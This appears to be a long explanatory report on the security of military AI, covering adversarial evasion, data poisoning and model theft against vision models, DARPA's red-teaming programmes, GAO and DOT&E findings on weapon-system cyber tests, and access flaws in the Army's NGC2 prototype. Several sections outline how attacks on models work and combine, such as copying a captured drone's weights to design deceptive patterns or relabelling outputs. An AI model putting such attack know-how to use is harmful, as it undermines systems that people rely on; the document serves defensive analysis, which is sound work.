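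Random guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy, so the model was close to useless in every case. Secrecy protected it only slightly. When the researchers blurred the uninformed attacker's training pictures to imitate an enemy with different sensors, accuracy under attack rose from 18% to 20%. They caution that the network was simple and the pictures unusually uniform, which made it easy to train a good substitute model. The attacker could also alter every pixel digitally, which isn't possible when the target is a physical object such as a tank. A military model trained on secret imagery should be harder to imitate, though the test doesn't measure how much harder.

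Two defences in the same test had serious drawbacks. One split the data to train three models, so that two could be kept in reserve in case someone stole the first. Each of the three was weaker than the full model, scoring 10% to 12% under the attack that reduced the full model to 18%. The other defence scrambled the pixels before they reached the model, which made the attacks much less effective but reduced the model's performance on ordinary pictures by a fifth.

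An attacker can achieve the same result as evasion by poisoning the training data, stealing the model, or breaking into the software. These methods have quite different requirements.

| Attack | What the attacker must reach | What the attacker must know | Usual obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | The scene in front of the sensor, or the data on its way to the model | Ideally the weights, but a similar model may do | Distance, angle, light, other sensors |
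| Data poisoning | The training data or its labels, or a place the defender films for training | How the defender collects and selects data | The defender may discard the data, and the effect comes only after training |
| Model theft | The model's answers to many queries, or the file of weights | Little in advance | Closed networks and limits on queries |
| Ordinary intrusion | A program, account or update route | A flaw in the software, or a stolen password | Network defences and patches |

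An enemy can sometimes poison a model's training data without breaking into any software. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter from a study for the US Air Force, points out that camouflage and deception can also corrupt the data that an opponent collects for training. If the drone's makers gather pictures over a road that the enemy uses, the enemy can arrange what appears in those pictures. However, the enemy has to wait for the next round of training and can't easily check whether the pictures were used.

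Stealing a model by querying it is unlikely to work against most military systems, because the enemy can seldom submit thousands of pictures and see the model's answers. Attackers face the same obstacle in civilian network defence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper about models that detect intruders in network traffic, argues that attackers can neither see such a model's gradients nor query it. It considers the most practical attack to be changing the traffic blindly, without any knowledge of the model. A captured drone, however, carries its model's weights on board, so whoever recovers it may be able to copy them unless the maker has encrypted them well.

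These attacks work well together. An intruder who copies the drone's weights from a server can compute deceptive patterns offline and test thousands of them on the copy without alerting anyone. But someone who can alter the drone's output doesn't need to deceive the model. Changing "tank" to "lorry" in the list of label names makes the drone report every tank it detects as a lorry, at any distance and in any light.

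An intruder still has a reason to prefer copying the weights and using them to design a painted pattern that deceives the model. Altering the output requires access during the battle, when the defenders may have fixed the vulnerability or cut the connection. A painted pattern works even after the intruder has lost access, at least until the defenders retrain the model. Smith and Ingram judge that, if the attacker has network access, intrusions against the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematical attacks on the model. On a closed military network, getting that access may take most of the effort.

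### Is the danger grave or exaggerated?

CSET's primer *Hacking AI* argues that defenders often can't patch learned flaws the way they patch flaws in ordinary software, and that attackers can exploit some learned flaws with little or no access to the victim's network, which leaves defenders little to detect. It also judges that defenders are losing, because attackers easily defeat most current defenses. The Belfer Center at Harvard lists the military among the five areas that attacks on AI affect most immediately.

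In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, an essay for NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre, Alhajjar (2022) argues that military systems are more likely than civilian ones to face adversarial examples. He notes that random noise rarely resembles an adversarial example, so a civilian system may go for years without meeting one, whereas military systems face an opponent with the time and ability to make them. Commanders also most want to send machines to places too dangerous for soldiers, where the enemy has the most control over what the sensors detect. The argument about incentives is sound, but his examples of consequences, such as a weapon that mistakes friendly vehicles for hostile ones, are hypothetical, and his evidence that the attacks work comes from civilian research on road signs and image classifiers.

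On the other side, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence that anyone outside a laboratory uses such methods. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. A security company then gave them data from its working detector of phishing sites, which are fake web pages that steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages. The vast majority looked unlike anything in its training data. They examined a small group of the others and found tricks known for decades, with no sign that attackers had used gradients.

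In a 2021 contest, teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The first- and third-place teams both relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than on algorithms. The winners needed 320 queries but submitted their solution last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Researchers usually count queries, but this doesn't measure time, which may matter most to a real attacker. Of the 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in money.

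The model is also rarely the only barrier an attacker faces. Facebook's spam filter, for example, has four layers that combine learned models with other methods, and deep learning matters most in the last. An attacker has to get past all four, and may never learn which layer caught the message or whether a model was involved.

The phishing evidence covers only pages about which the detector was uncertain. An attacker with a good optimization method would aim for pages that the detector classifies as safe with high confidence, and the sample would not include those. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that real attackers may compute gradients and that nobody can yet prove whether they do.

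Criminals' behavior is also an imperfect guide to what armies will do. A spammer whose message fails can send a million more, so a cheap trick can be profitable even if it rarely works. An army may have one bridge to hide for one night, and will pay more for a reliable method. But armies also look for cheaper methods, and nothing in the contest results suggests that a military engineer would compute an adversarial pattern if a canvas cover would work.

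Much of the disagreement is about what counts as deceiving a model. The evidence against gradient-based attacks is fairly good for civilian systems, and the RAND tests give a physical reason to doubt that computed patterns work at long range. Neither shows that models are hard to fool by simpler means. In RAND's tests, static and a lowered sampling rate, which require no gradients, did more damage than the gradient-based attack. CSET's claim that an enemy can exploit learned flaws without touching the network holds up well if it covers simple methods such as tarpaulins. Andrew Lohn wrote the CSET primer and was also one of the RAND researchers, so the two positions are evidently compatible.

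RAND's reassuring conclusion is also narrow, because its researchers left out decoys, which make a model report targets that aren't there, and attacks that enter through the network. An enemy may find decoys easier than concealment, since a few convincing fakes can occupy the analysts who have to check every detection. Zhang and colleagues note that decoys also carry a risk for the enemy, because every decoy gives the defenders a new example for retraining.

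The National Academies committee ranks the dangers differently from CSET. It considers network access the most likely route to corrupting an AI system, and says that traditional threats, such as software flaws, insiders and compromised suppliers, often outweigh newer ones. It therefore treats strong cyber defence as the first line of protection against many, and probably most, attacks on the model as well. This is expert judgement rather than a count of incidents, but it follows from how the attacks combine, because keeping intruders out of the network also keeps them from the weights, the training data and the output. The committee adds that an enemy can still use camouflage and concealment against a system whose networks are perfectly secure.

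### Evidence from the field

In the best-known field case, satellite photographs from 2023 showed car tyres laid across the wings and bodies of Russian Tu-95 bombers at Engels air base. Some observers thought the tyres were meant to protect the aircraft from small drones. Others suggested they were meant to confuse missiles that compare a camera picture with a stored image of the target. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres on a plane's wings, for example, make it hard for many computer-vision models to recognize the plane.

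Her remark makes the second explanation more plausible, but it is an official's illustration, not a published test. The photographs show that the tyres were there, but not why, or whether any missile missed because of them. If the tyres did work, they were, like the tarpaulin, a cheap change to the scene that could be found without computing a gradient.

DARPA has approached the problem through two programmes. GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), announced in 2019, concentrated on defences. Its researchers published tools including Armory, a platform for testing attacks and defences under the same conditions, and APRICOT, a set of about 1,000 photographs of printed patches in ordinary surroundings. These made laboratory comparisons fairer but couldn't show how an attack would affect a fielded weapon.

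DARPA's *SABER* page states that nobody has practically demonstrated adversarial attacks on AI in operational settings, and that the security risks of AI on the battlefield therefore remain largely unknown. This weakens confident claims on either side of this question. The programme, whose full name is Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness, is meant to fill that gap. It is building a red team that combines physical tricks, attacks on models, intrusion and electronic warfare such as jamming.

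*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) lays out two nine-month exercises. In one, the red team tries to slow a self-driving ground vehicle as it crosses rough terrain. In the other, it tries to make an autonomous drone fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. In the drone plan, jamming cuts off the human operator, and false sensor data then misleads the software that takes over. The red team may use intrusion as a way in, but only if it makes the AI fail, so just crashing the vehicle's computer doesn't count.

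The programme scores its red team with a formula:

R = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack, each scaled to a common range, and the three θ values are the weights given to P, T and C, which add up to one. If an attack halves the vehicle's speed, P is 0.5. If T is 0.4, C is 0.3 and the weights are equal, the denominator is 0.4 and R is 2.5. The goal for the last experiment in each exercise is an R 40% above the starting value, or 3.5 in this example. Unlike most of the papers that Apruzzese and colleagues surveyed, SABER counts the attacker's time and money. The score still depends on how the organizers set the weights, so two programmes could rank the same attacks differently.

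DARPA also plans to give the red team different amounts of information about each system, to see how much access matters. That would repeat RAND's comparison on real vehicles instead of tiny pictures. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a 24-month programme. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports that the agency had awarded BAE Systems a $3.9 million contract for it by February 2026. If the 24 months began around then, the work will run into early 2028. Part of it is classified, so the public may never see the most useful findings.

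## What have security tests of military systems found?

Between 2012 and 2017, US testers using mostly simple methods found flaws that could stop the mission in nearly every major weapon system they tested late in its development. These findings come from *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress.

Most results come from operational testing, in which testers try a nearly finished system under realistic conditions with the people who will use it. Developmental testing happens earlier, while engineers can still change the design cheaply. A Pentagon office called the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees operational testing and reports on it to Congress every year.

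### How the testers got in

GAO's auditors read the test reports for selected systems, including at least one from each service, and interviewed officials from nine large acquisition programmes. They did not name the systems, because the vulnerabilities of particular weapons are classified.

In one test, two people gained access to a weapon system in an hour and full control of it in a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A Pentagon test official told GAO that such times are a poor measure of security because a determined enemy can spend months or years on one system. Against such an enemy, the official said, it makes no difference whether a password takes a few hours or a few days to guess. GAO accepted the point and kept the nine-second figure only to show how easily the team got in.

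Attackers could get some passwords without guessing them. Several systems included commercial or open-source software that still had its default password, which the testers looked up on the internet. In another system, regular users had fewer permissions than administrators, but internal messages were unencrypted, so a regular user could read an administrator's username and password as they crossed the network and log in with them.

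Once inside, teams could often move through the system and gain further permissions. One team took over the operators' terminals, watched their screens live and could manipulate the system. Another displayed a message telling users to insert two quarters to continue. A third downloaded 100 gigabytes of data. Parts of some systems shut down when testers merely scanned them, and one team had to stop for safety reasons after a scan.

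Some systems did better. One kept out remote attackers, but not insiders or people who could get close to it, such as visitors touring a ship.

Testers also exploited flaws that programme officials already knew about. One programme had corrected only 1 of the 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment, and testers used the same vulnerabilities to take control. Its officials said that they had found a solution but that it had not been put in place because of a contractor error. In another test, the team exploited 10 known vulnerabilities.

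### What the operators noticed

One test team worked inside a system for several weeks without being detected. Another deliberately made its activity easy to notice, and the operators still missed it. Several systems logged the intrusions, but the operators didn't read the logs. One intrusion detector correctly flagged the testers, but its warning light was always red, so the operators had learned to ignore it. When a team rebooted a system to simulate an attack on its availability, the operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal for that system.

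Operators of AI systems could easily fall into the same habit of mistaking attacks for ordinary faults. Even a good vehicle recognizer makes mistakes, so an operator who sees a tank labeled "lorry" could assume it's a routine error. This is an inference, since GAO's example involved crashes rather than wrong labels.

Operators who noticed an attack couldn't always respond effectively. In one test, they tried to block the intruders, who easily got around the block. In another, they needed outside help to restore the system.

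### Why officials discounted the results

Many programme officials told GAO that their systems were secure, including some whose systems had never had a cybersecurity assessment. Officials at one agency supported this claim with a list of security controls rather than test results. Listing controls does not show that they work. For example, officials could have listed the separate permissions for users and administrators on the system with the unencrypted messages, even though those permissions were ineffective.

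Several officials also pointed out that weapons typically have no direct internet connection. But radio and radar receivers take in outside data too, as the drone's data link does.

Other officials had seen test results but considered them unrealistic because the testers had more information and access than an enemy would. Test organizations and the National Security Agency replied that enemies don't face the testers' limits on time and money, and that the extra information helps a short test imitate a capable opponent. This reply is convincing if the opponent is a large state with years to prepare, but less so if the question is how well the outer defences would hold against anyone else. The dispute doesn't affect the findings about default passwords, which anyone could have looked up.

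### Earlier and later findings

Earlier tests had found similar problems. In its report for fiscal 2013, DOT&E counted about 400 vulnerabilities in 33 systems, according to Defense Daily's *DOT&E Finds More Than 400 Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*. That is roughly 12 per system, but the count doesn't show how serious each vulnerability was, and it partly reflects how long the testers looked. Developmental testing could have found about 90% of them, which is more informative because it means ordinary checks could have caught most of these flaws when they were cheaper to repair.

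The next year's report covered more than 40 systems and again found vulnerabilities that earlier technical testing could have reduced. Many of the vulnerabilities involved weak passwords, outdated or badly installed software, and unnecessary network services, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. For fiscal 2017, DOT&E found persistent flaws in software patching, according to Defense Daily's *DOT&E Report*.

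By fiscal 2018, red teams found the Pentagon's networks harder to breach. Edwards (2019), in *DoD’s Operational Test & Evaluation Report Assesses Pentagon’s Cybersecurity Posture*, quotes DOT&E's estimate that defences were still not improving faster than adversaries' capabilities. These reports can't establish a reliable trend because some findings concern weapons and others concern office networks.

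GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021) found that selected programmes had carried out or planned more cybersecurity testing during development than earlier programmes had. The 2013 figures had shown the need for this. But three of the five programmes it examined had awarded contracts with no cybersecurity requirements. A contractor only has to deliver what the contract specifies, so the government may have to pay to repair flaws found in testing. The Army has since published the guidance that GAO recommended. GAO still lists its recommendations for the Navy and the Marine Corps as open, although the Navy had expected to finish a new instruction in early fiscal 2025.

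### Testing since 2025

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) still urges testers to find cyber vulnerabilities early, when they are much cheaper to fix. To speed this up, the office wants to greatly reduce, or even end, the separation between contractor, developmental and operational tests. Combining them should expose flaws sooner, but it could also make the final test less independent, because evaluators would rely more on data from the people who built the system.

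The report also calls for large investments in test facilities, partly so that testers can imitate enemy systems that use AI. In its chapter on test resources, DOT&E describes gaps in the military's ability to test long-range attacks that depend on several networked systems.

Its most direct criticism of current practice concerns the Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture, a set of systems that US Cyber Command uses to plan, rehearse and carry out cyber operations. According to DOT&E's *Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture (JCWA)*, the services continue to field parts of it "with insufficient testing". Developers release small, frequent software updates, and the services' test agencies can't keep up. Nobody ran an operational test of the whole architecture in fiscal 2024 or 2025.

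The individual parts did undergo some testing, mostly for resistance to cyber attack. But an attacker who gets into one part can try to move to the next, and only a test of the whole architecture would show how far the attacker could get. DOT&E had too little data to judge whether the architecture would keep working under attack, which is different from finding the software insecure. The chapter doesn't describe any of this software as machine learning, but AI software updated just as often would presumably strain the test agencies in the same way.

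DOT&E has lost much of its staff. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its workforce and drop any functions that were redundant or not required by law. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June, concluded that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. The remaining staff told GAO that they had to cover more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings.

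GAO's table of civilian positions adds up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026, but Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives the starting figure as 126. Cyber testing ended up less affected by the cuts than most other areas. The office's Cyber Assessment Program fell from 10 positions to 5, then recovered to 9, while the group that oversees land weapons fell from 19 to 4 and recovered only to 5. The office also closed a directorate whose work included emerging technologies, and its staff reported gaps in expertise on electronic warfare. Both losses could affect the testing of AI that relies on sensors and radio links.

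The number of programmes under DOT&E's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. The drop overstates the effect of the cuts, because some programmes had finished testing and others had ended or merged. A bigger gap may be in the "middle tier of acquisition", a route that lets the services field equipment faster by skipping some of the usual steps. As of February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 active efforts on this route. Defense News points out that GAO identified a risk but did not confirm any case of a defective system reaching troops because of the cuts.

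Section 1507 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026 limits the Pentagon's ability to eliminate red teams, which play the attacker in security tests. But red teams are of limited use if too few people are left to choose what they test and follow up on what they find.

In a separate review of weapon-testing policy, GAO recommended that the Pentagon involve testers in acquisition planning and test products in repeated rounds as they are developed. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five, and rejected one.

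The public can also now see less of the record. On 30 July 2026, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, according to POGO (2026), an advocacy group that has since published copies. The files were still available at their direct addresses on 17 August. By the end of that month, readers needed a Pentagon access card to read them, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

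A defence official said the reports were removed because adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of US vulnerabilities from them. This is a real concern, since software can now quickly combine remarks scattered across thousands of pages. But the law requires an unclassified annual report, and foreign governments have had years to copy the old ones. The removal therefore restricts American readers more than well-prepared adversaries.

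### How far the test results reach

The GAO findings can't give a failure rate for US weapons. GAO chose programmes to cover different services and types of equipment, and warned that its examples don't apply to all systems. It also had no evidence that untested systems were more or less secure than tested ones.

The test results may also overstate or understate the flaws in systems that are in service. The tests took place before the systems entered service, so programmes may have repaired some of the flaws before any soldier used the equipment. But testers also miss many flaws. Most assessments last between a few days and a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. Teams also look for the easiest way in rather than for every vulnerability, so a failed break-in is weak evidence that a system is secure.

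Testers also face limits that an enemy would not. One team was not allowed to attack a contractor's corporate network, even though the system being tested relied on it. Another team couldn't use classified networks, and a third worked in a laboratory with simulated communications. The tests that GAO reviewed generally left out industrial control systems, which run equipment such as a ship's engines, and none covered counterfeit parts.

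Secrecy limits what the Pentagon can learn from its own tests. Details of vulnerabilities in weapons already in service are typically classified Top Secret or higher. Officials from one programme with many connections to other systems told GAO they couldn't find out about those systems' vulnerabilities. Some experts said designers repeat flawed designs because nobody has told them the designs failed elsewhere.

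Most of the tested systems probably contained no machine learning, which is the main limit on what these tests show about AI. GAO doesn't identify the systems, but they were large weapon programmes that had reached testing by 2017, and their designs were often much older. The findings on passwords, encryption and unread logs still apply to the software around an AI model, because a login works the same way with or without a model behind it. However, they provide no evidence on how often military models have flaws learned in training.

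### Tests of military AI itself

The Pentagon has published very little about red-team attacks on its own AI. RAND's trials with a Jeep and printed patches are public, but they used detectors that the researchers had trained themselves. The results of DARPA's SABER exercises may stay partly secret. The Army's assessment of its Next Generation Command and Control prototype became public, but it mainly concerned access and software controls. ChatGPT underwent months of security testing before it was added to GenAI.mil, but no published results let outsiders judge how well it resists prompt injection.

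Secrecy is one reason, and immature testing methods are another. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a page from the Pentagon's research and engineering office, describes the methods and tools for assessing such systems as still emerging. It adds that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components.

A simple calculation shows part of the difficulty. A tester can establish with one attempt whether a default password still works. A model's error rate takes many trials. Let p be the share of covered tanks that the drone's model gets wrong. If the trials are independent, the chance that it labels n covered tanks correctly in a row is

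(1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1% and n at 300, this comes to about 5%. So after 300 correct answers out of 300, the testers could only just rule out an error rate of 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. In general, n trials without an error rule out error rates above about 3/n. To rule out an error rate of one in 10,000, the testers would need about 30,000 different pictures of covered tanks and no mistakes on any of them.

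That result would still hold only for pictures like those in the test. An enemy will deliberately keep looking for camouflage that the testers never tried. A red team can search in the same way, and one success proves that a weakness exists. If the team finds nothing, what that means depends on how hard and cleverly it searched, so a useful report would have to state how much time, access and knowledge the team had.

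## Which design mistakes have opened military AI systems to attack?

The publicly known design mistakes in military systems are mostly old and simple. Designers gave users more access than their work required, kept no record of what users did, admitted outside applications without checking them, left radio links open, or didn't plan how a machine should handle bad input. All of these are flaws in the software around the model, and an attacker can exploit them without knowing anything about the model itself.

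Engineers have had advice against most of these mistakes for half a century. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for shared computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They added two from physical security that they thought applied less well to computers. The mistakes in this section break the following principles.

| Design mistake | Principle | What the principle requires |
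|---|---|---|
| Access wider than the user's task needs | Least privilege | Every user and program has only the permissions the job requires |
| No record of what users do | Compromise recording | A reliable record reveals when someone has reached protected information |
| Outside applications admitted unchecked | Fail-safe defaults | The system refuses access unless someone has established a reason to grant it |
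| Links without encryption or proof of sender | Open design and complete mediation | Security depends on secret keys, not on the enemy's ignorance, and the system checks the source and authority of every request |
| No safe state when an input is wrong | Fail-safe defaults, extended from access to behaviour | An error leaves the system in a safe condition |

Saltzer and Schroeder offered the principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. A design that breaks one may still be sound, but someone should be able to explain why. Smith (2012) reports in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* that least privilege has become standard security practice, while complete mediation and simplicity have not been widely adopted. A recent US Army prototype lacked even least privilege.

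### The Army's battlefield network

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is meant to replace many systems that exchange data badly and give Army commanders a single picture of the battlefield. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) describes its four layers: the applications soldiers use, a data layer that supplies those applications with shared information, an infrastructure layer that provides computing and storage, and a transport layer that moves the data by radio and satellite. The data layer is also meant to provide AI and machine-learning services, so problems with access to the data could also affect the AI.

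In 2025, the Army gave Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, a $100 million contract to build a prototype battlefield communication system with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies. Anduril said it had a version working in a field test eight weeks later. On 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorizing the prototype, signed an internal memo about its security. Pomerleau first reported on the memo in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, and Stone (2025) reported more of its contents for Reuters in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*.

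The memo stated that the Army could not control who saw what, observe what users were doing, or verify that the software was secure. It concluded that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk" because of the likelihood that an adversary would gain lasting, undetectable access.

### Access wider than the task needs

According to Stone, the prototype let any authorized user open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance or need. The memo warned that any user could therefore misuse classified information.

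Under such a rule, the least important account is as useful to a spy as the commander's. If an enemy captured a supply clerk's tablet while the clerk was logged in, least privilege would limit the enemy to information about fuel and ammunition deliveries. In the prototype as the memo described it, the enemy could also have read everything else on the network.

The mistake is easy to make in a system designed to remove barriers between data. In GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*, Lt. Gen. Jeth Rey, who oversees the Army's networks, complained that data sat in separate places and described a plan to bring it together and apply AI to it. Separate systems are inconvenient, but they also limit what one stolen account can reach, so designers who combine them have to limit each account's access deliberately.

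The usual replacement is a check in the data layer. Each item has a label giving its classification and subject, and each request includes the user's identity. The layer compares the two and refuses the request unless a rule allows it. Because an officer may unexpectedly need data the rules deny them, designers often add an emergency override that grants access at once and alerts a supervisor.

AI makes the check harder to design because a language model that has read all the data can reveal a secret in a summary, even to a user who could not open the original file. The safest arrangement is for the model to fetch material with the permissions of the person asking, not with its own broader ones. Whose permissions the model uses matters even more when agents can act as well as read. Saltzer and Schroeder described an early partial remedy for leaks in a system called ADEPT, which gave each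 output file the highest classification among its inputs. A modern system could label a model's summaries in the same way, though the labels would then keep people from using many harmless summaries.

Excessive access can have causes other than haste on a new prototype. Advana, a data repository for the whole US defence department, draws on 437 financial and non-financial systems. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office is responsible for its controls. The DoW Inspector General (2026) found that the office had connected 78 of 387 non-financial systems, about one in five, without first agreeing terms for sharing the data. It also faulted how the office had granted access to 26 of the 29 privileged users. These practices failed to meet federal security standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, but they aren't evidence of a break-in.

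### No record of what users do

The NGC2 prototype also kept no log of users' actions, according to the memo. Because users had such wide access, a log would have been the main way to detect misuse.

Saltzer and Schroeder gave a military example of why records of intrusions matter. An army that knows the enemy has seen its tactical plan can make a different one, but an army that doesn't know may carry out a plan the enemy has prepared for. They still doubted that such records were reliable, because an intruder who controls a computer can also erase its logs. Designers now commonly send log entries to a separate machine that accepts additions but no changes. Logs also have to be read, and GAO's earlier reviews found weapon systems that had recorded intrusions in logs their operators never opened.

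Besides logins, a system that uses AI needs to log each input, the version of the model that processed it, the model's output and who changed anything afterwards. Without these records, investigators can't tell whether a tank displayed as a "lorry" is the result of an altered label or a model's mistake. The same records would help engineers find poisoned training data, provided that each picture can be traced to the account that supplied it. They need their own access limits because they would show an enemy what the army was looking at.

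### Outside applications admitted unchecked

The prototype hosted third-party applications that had not been through an Army security assessment. Stone reports that one contained 25 high-severity code vulnerabilities, and that three others under review each had more than 200 vulnerabilities still to assess. Such counts can overstate the number of exploitable flaws, because automated scanners produce many false alarms and report flaws that no attacker could reach, but nobody can tell which ones matter until someone assesses them.

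The memo, as quoted by Pomerleau, explained that there seemed to be "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without oversight. Fail-safe defaults keep an application off the platform until it has passed its checks, but the prototype apparently allowed applications on before they had passed.

A simple calculation shows how the risk grows with the number of applications. Assume that a platform hosts 40 applications, that each has a 2% chance of containing a flaw an attacker can exploit, and that these chances are independent. The 2% is invented. The chance that all 40 are free of such flaws is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%, so the chance of at least one is

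1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 55%

The result is 33% assuming 1% per application, and 87% assuming 5%. What an attacker can do after getting into one application matters more.

Suppose each of the 40 applications has a one in 50 chance of having a flaw, and an attacker wants to reach the one that plans artillery fire. If the applications aren't isolated from one another, the attacker has a 55% chance of reaching it, because a flaw in any application is enough. Perfect isolation would reduce the chance to 2%, since the flaw would have to be in the artillery planner itself. To reach 2% without isolation, the Army would have to cut each application's chance of a flaw to about one in 2,000, which no inspection process is likely to achieve. Imperfect isolation also helps. If an attacker who had compromised another application could break through the isolation one time in ten, the chance of reaching the planner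 would be about 7%.

To isolate applications, engineers run each one in its own compartment, with its own identity and short lists of the data it may read or change and the programs it may contact. The compartment blocks everything else. This applies the principle of least privilege to programs instead of people. Isolation slows the system somewhat and requires a lot of configuration, and an application that needs data from ten others will still have ten routes out of its compartment.

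The least realistic assumption is that flaws occur independently. Applications from different companies often contain the same open-source libraries, and the same scanner may miss the same mistake in all of them. In the extreme case, every flaw comes from one shared library. Each application still has a 2% chance of being flawed, but the chance of at least one flaw on the platform is also 2%, far below 55%. When that flaw exists, however, it is in all 40 applications, and isolation provides little protection because the attacker can use the same method on each. Real platforms fall somewhere between. If half of each application's risk came from a shared library and half from its own code, the chance of at least one flaw would be about 34%, and the chance of a flaw common to all 40 applications would be 1%.

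Isolating applications from one another works well against a mistake in a single application, but poorly against a mistake in a library that many of them share. To deal with shared mistakes, the Army would need to know which libraries each application contains and be able to replace a flawed one quickly everywhere it is used.

### What the companies and the Army answered

Anduril told Stone that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that normal development work had already dealt with the concerns. According to Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, the company later said that early reviews had found vulnerabilities in the testing environment and that engineers had corrected them within weeks. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform, but the memo also criticized applications that other companies had supplied and the way the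 whole system granted access.

Army chief information officer Leonel Garciga said the service had worked with the developer to sort and mitigate the vulnerabilities (Collins, 2025). In an interview on 3 October 2025, he told Stone that many of the problems had taken days or weeks to fix and that he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities to work on.

These replies are plausible. An official review is meant to find problems in a prototype, and this one found them before the Army had given the system to most of its units. Access rules and logging can also be repaired quickly if the platform already supports them and they only need to be configured, but repairs would take much longer if programmers had to add a check to every application. Nobody who replied explained which kind of repair was needed, and the people who announced the repairs were responsible for the system.

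The U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) reports that the 4th Infantry Division used NGC2 in a May 2026 exercise that included cyber and electromagnetic attacks based on real threats, but it doesn't describe how the network held up. According to GAO, an Army evaluation of a test in January and February 2026 praised progress in every layer but deferred a review of the system's vulnerabilities to later events.

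### The network in 2026

By the summer of 2026, NGC2 combined more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* describes a stricter process for approving applications. Joe Welch, the official in charge of modernizing command and control, said every application goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers use it. Security teams keep scanning afterwards, and the Army has turned away vendors that couldn't meet its requirements.

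This addresses the memo's complaint about unassessed applications fairly directly, but it addresses the complaint about access less well. A code scanner checks for known kinds of faulty code, so it won't catch a rule that works as written but lets every user read everything. To find that problem, someone has to log in as a clerk and try to open the commander's files.

During recent testing, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether an attacker had compromised it. Axios doesn't report what they found, but the episode suggests that the platform now has the monitoring it needed to detect odd behaviour and the separation it needed to cut off one application while the others keep running. Automatic quarantine also creates a new risk, because an enemy who learns what triggers it could deliberately set it off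 and disable an army's artillery planner during a battle. Commanders need to decide in advance which applications the software may cut off by itself and which require a human decision.

The soldiers' tablets illustrate another principle, which Saltzer and Schroeder called psychological acceptability. A protection must be easy enough that people routinely use it correctly. An earlier version of the tablet software made troops enter long, complex passwords repeatedly while wearing combat gloves and riding in moving vehicles. This gave them an incentive to leave a tablet unlocked or write the password on it. Commanders pressed the vendors to redesign the process, and soldiers can now log in once while other controls work in the background.

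The new design's single login creates its own weakness, because the system relies on the stored result of an earlier check. Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to be sceptical of such stored results, because the user's authority may have changed since the check. If an enemy takes a tablet from a wounded soldier, the login stays valid until the system withdraws it. The background controls therefore have to detect the loss quickly, or someone has to be able to cancel the login from elsewhere, which is difficult when the tablet has no connection. In the exercise, some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of the platform because of connectivity problems.

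The Army has also decided to rely on one data layer. It tested Anduril's prototype with the 4th Infantry Division while testing Lockheed Martin's with the 25th, then chose Anduril in June 2026 to lead a common version. Anduril's Lattice software will be the backbone for both divisions, and the company hoped to finish integrating its layer at the 25th by the end of the year, according to DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline*.

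That choice conflicts with least common mechanism, the principle that designers should minimize the machinery that all users depend on. A serious flaw in the shared layer would affect every unit that uses it, and the Army tentatively plans to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032. But a common layer also has a strong advantage, because it gives the Army one place to check every request for data and one program to repair, whereas two layers would need two sets of access rules that agree with each other. On balance the common layer is defensible, but it needs far more testing than any single application, because isolation between the 40 applications in the calculation above would give little protection if an attacker controlled the layer that feeds them all.

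The schedule will make careful testing harder. An official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* said the biggest risk to national defence is moving too slowly, not too fast. In August 2026, Welch acknowledged that the next units will have less time to prepare than the two test divisions had, DefenseScoop reported. The memo had attributed several of the flaws it described to haste.

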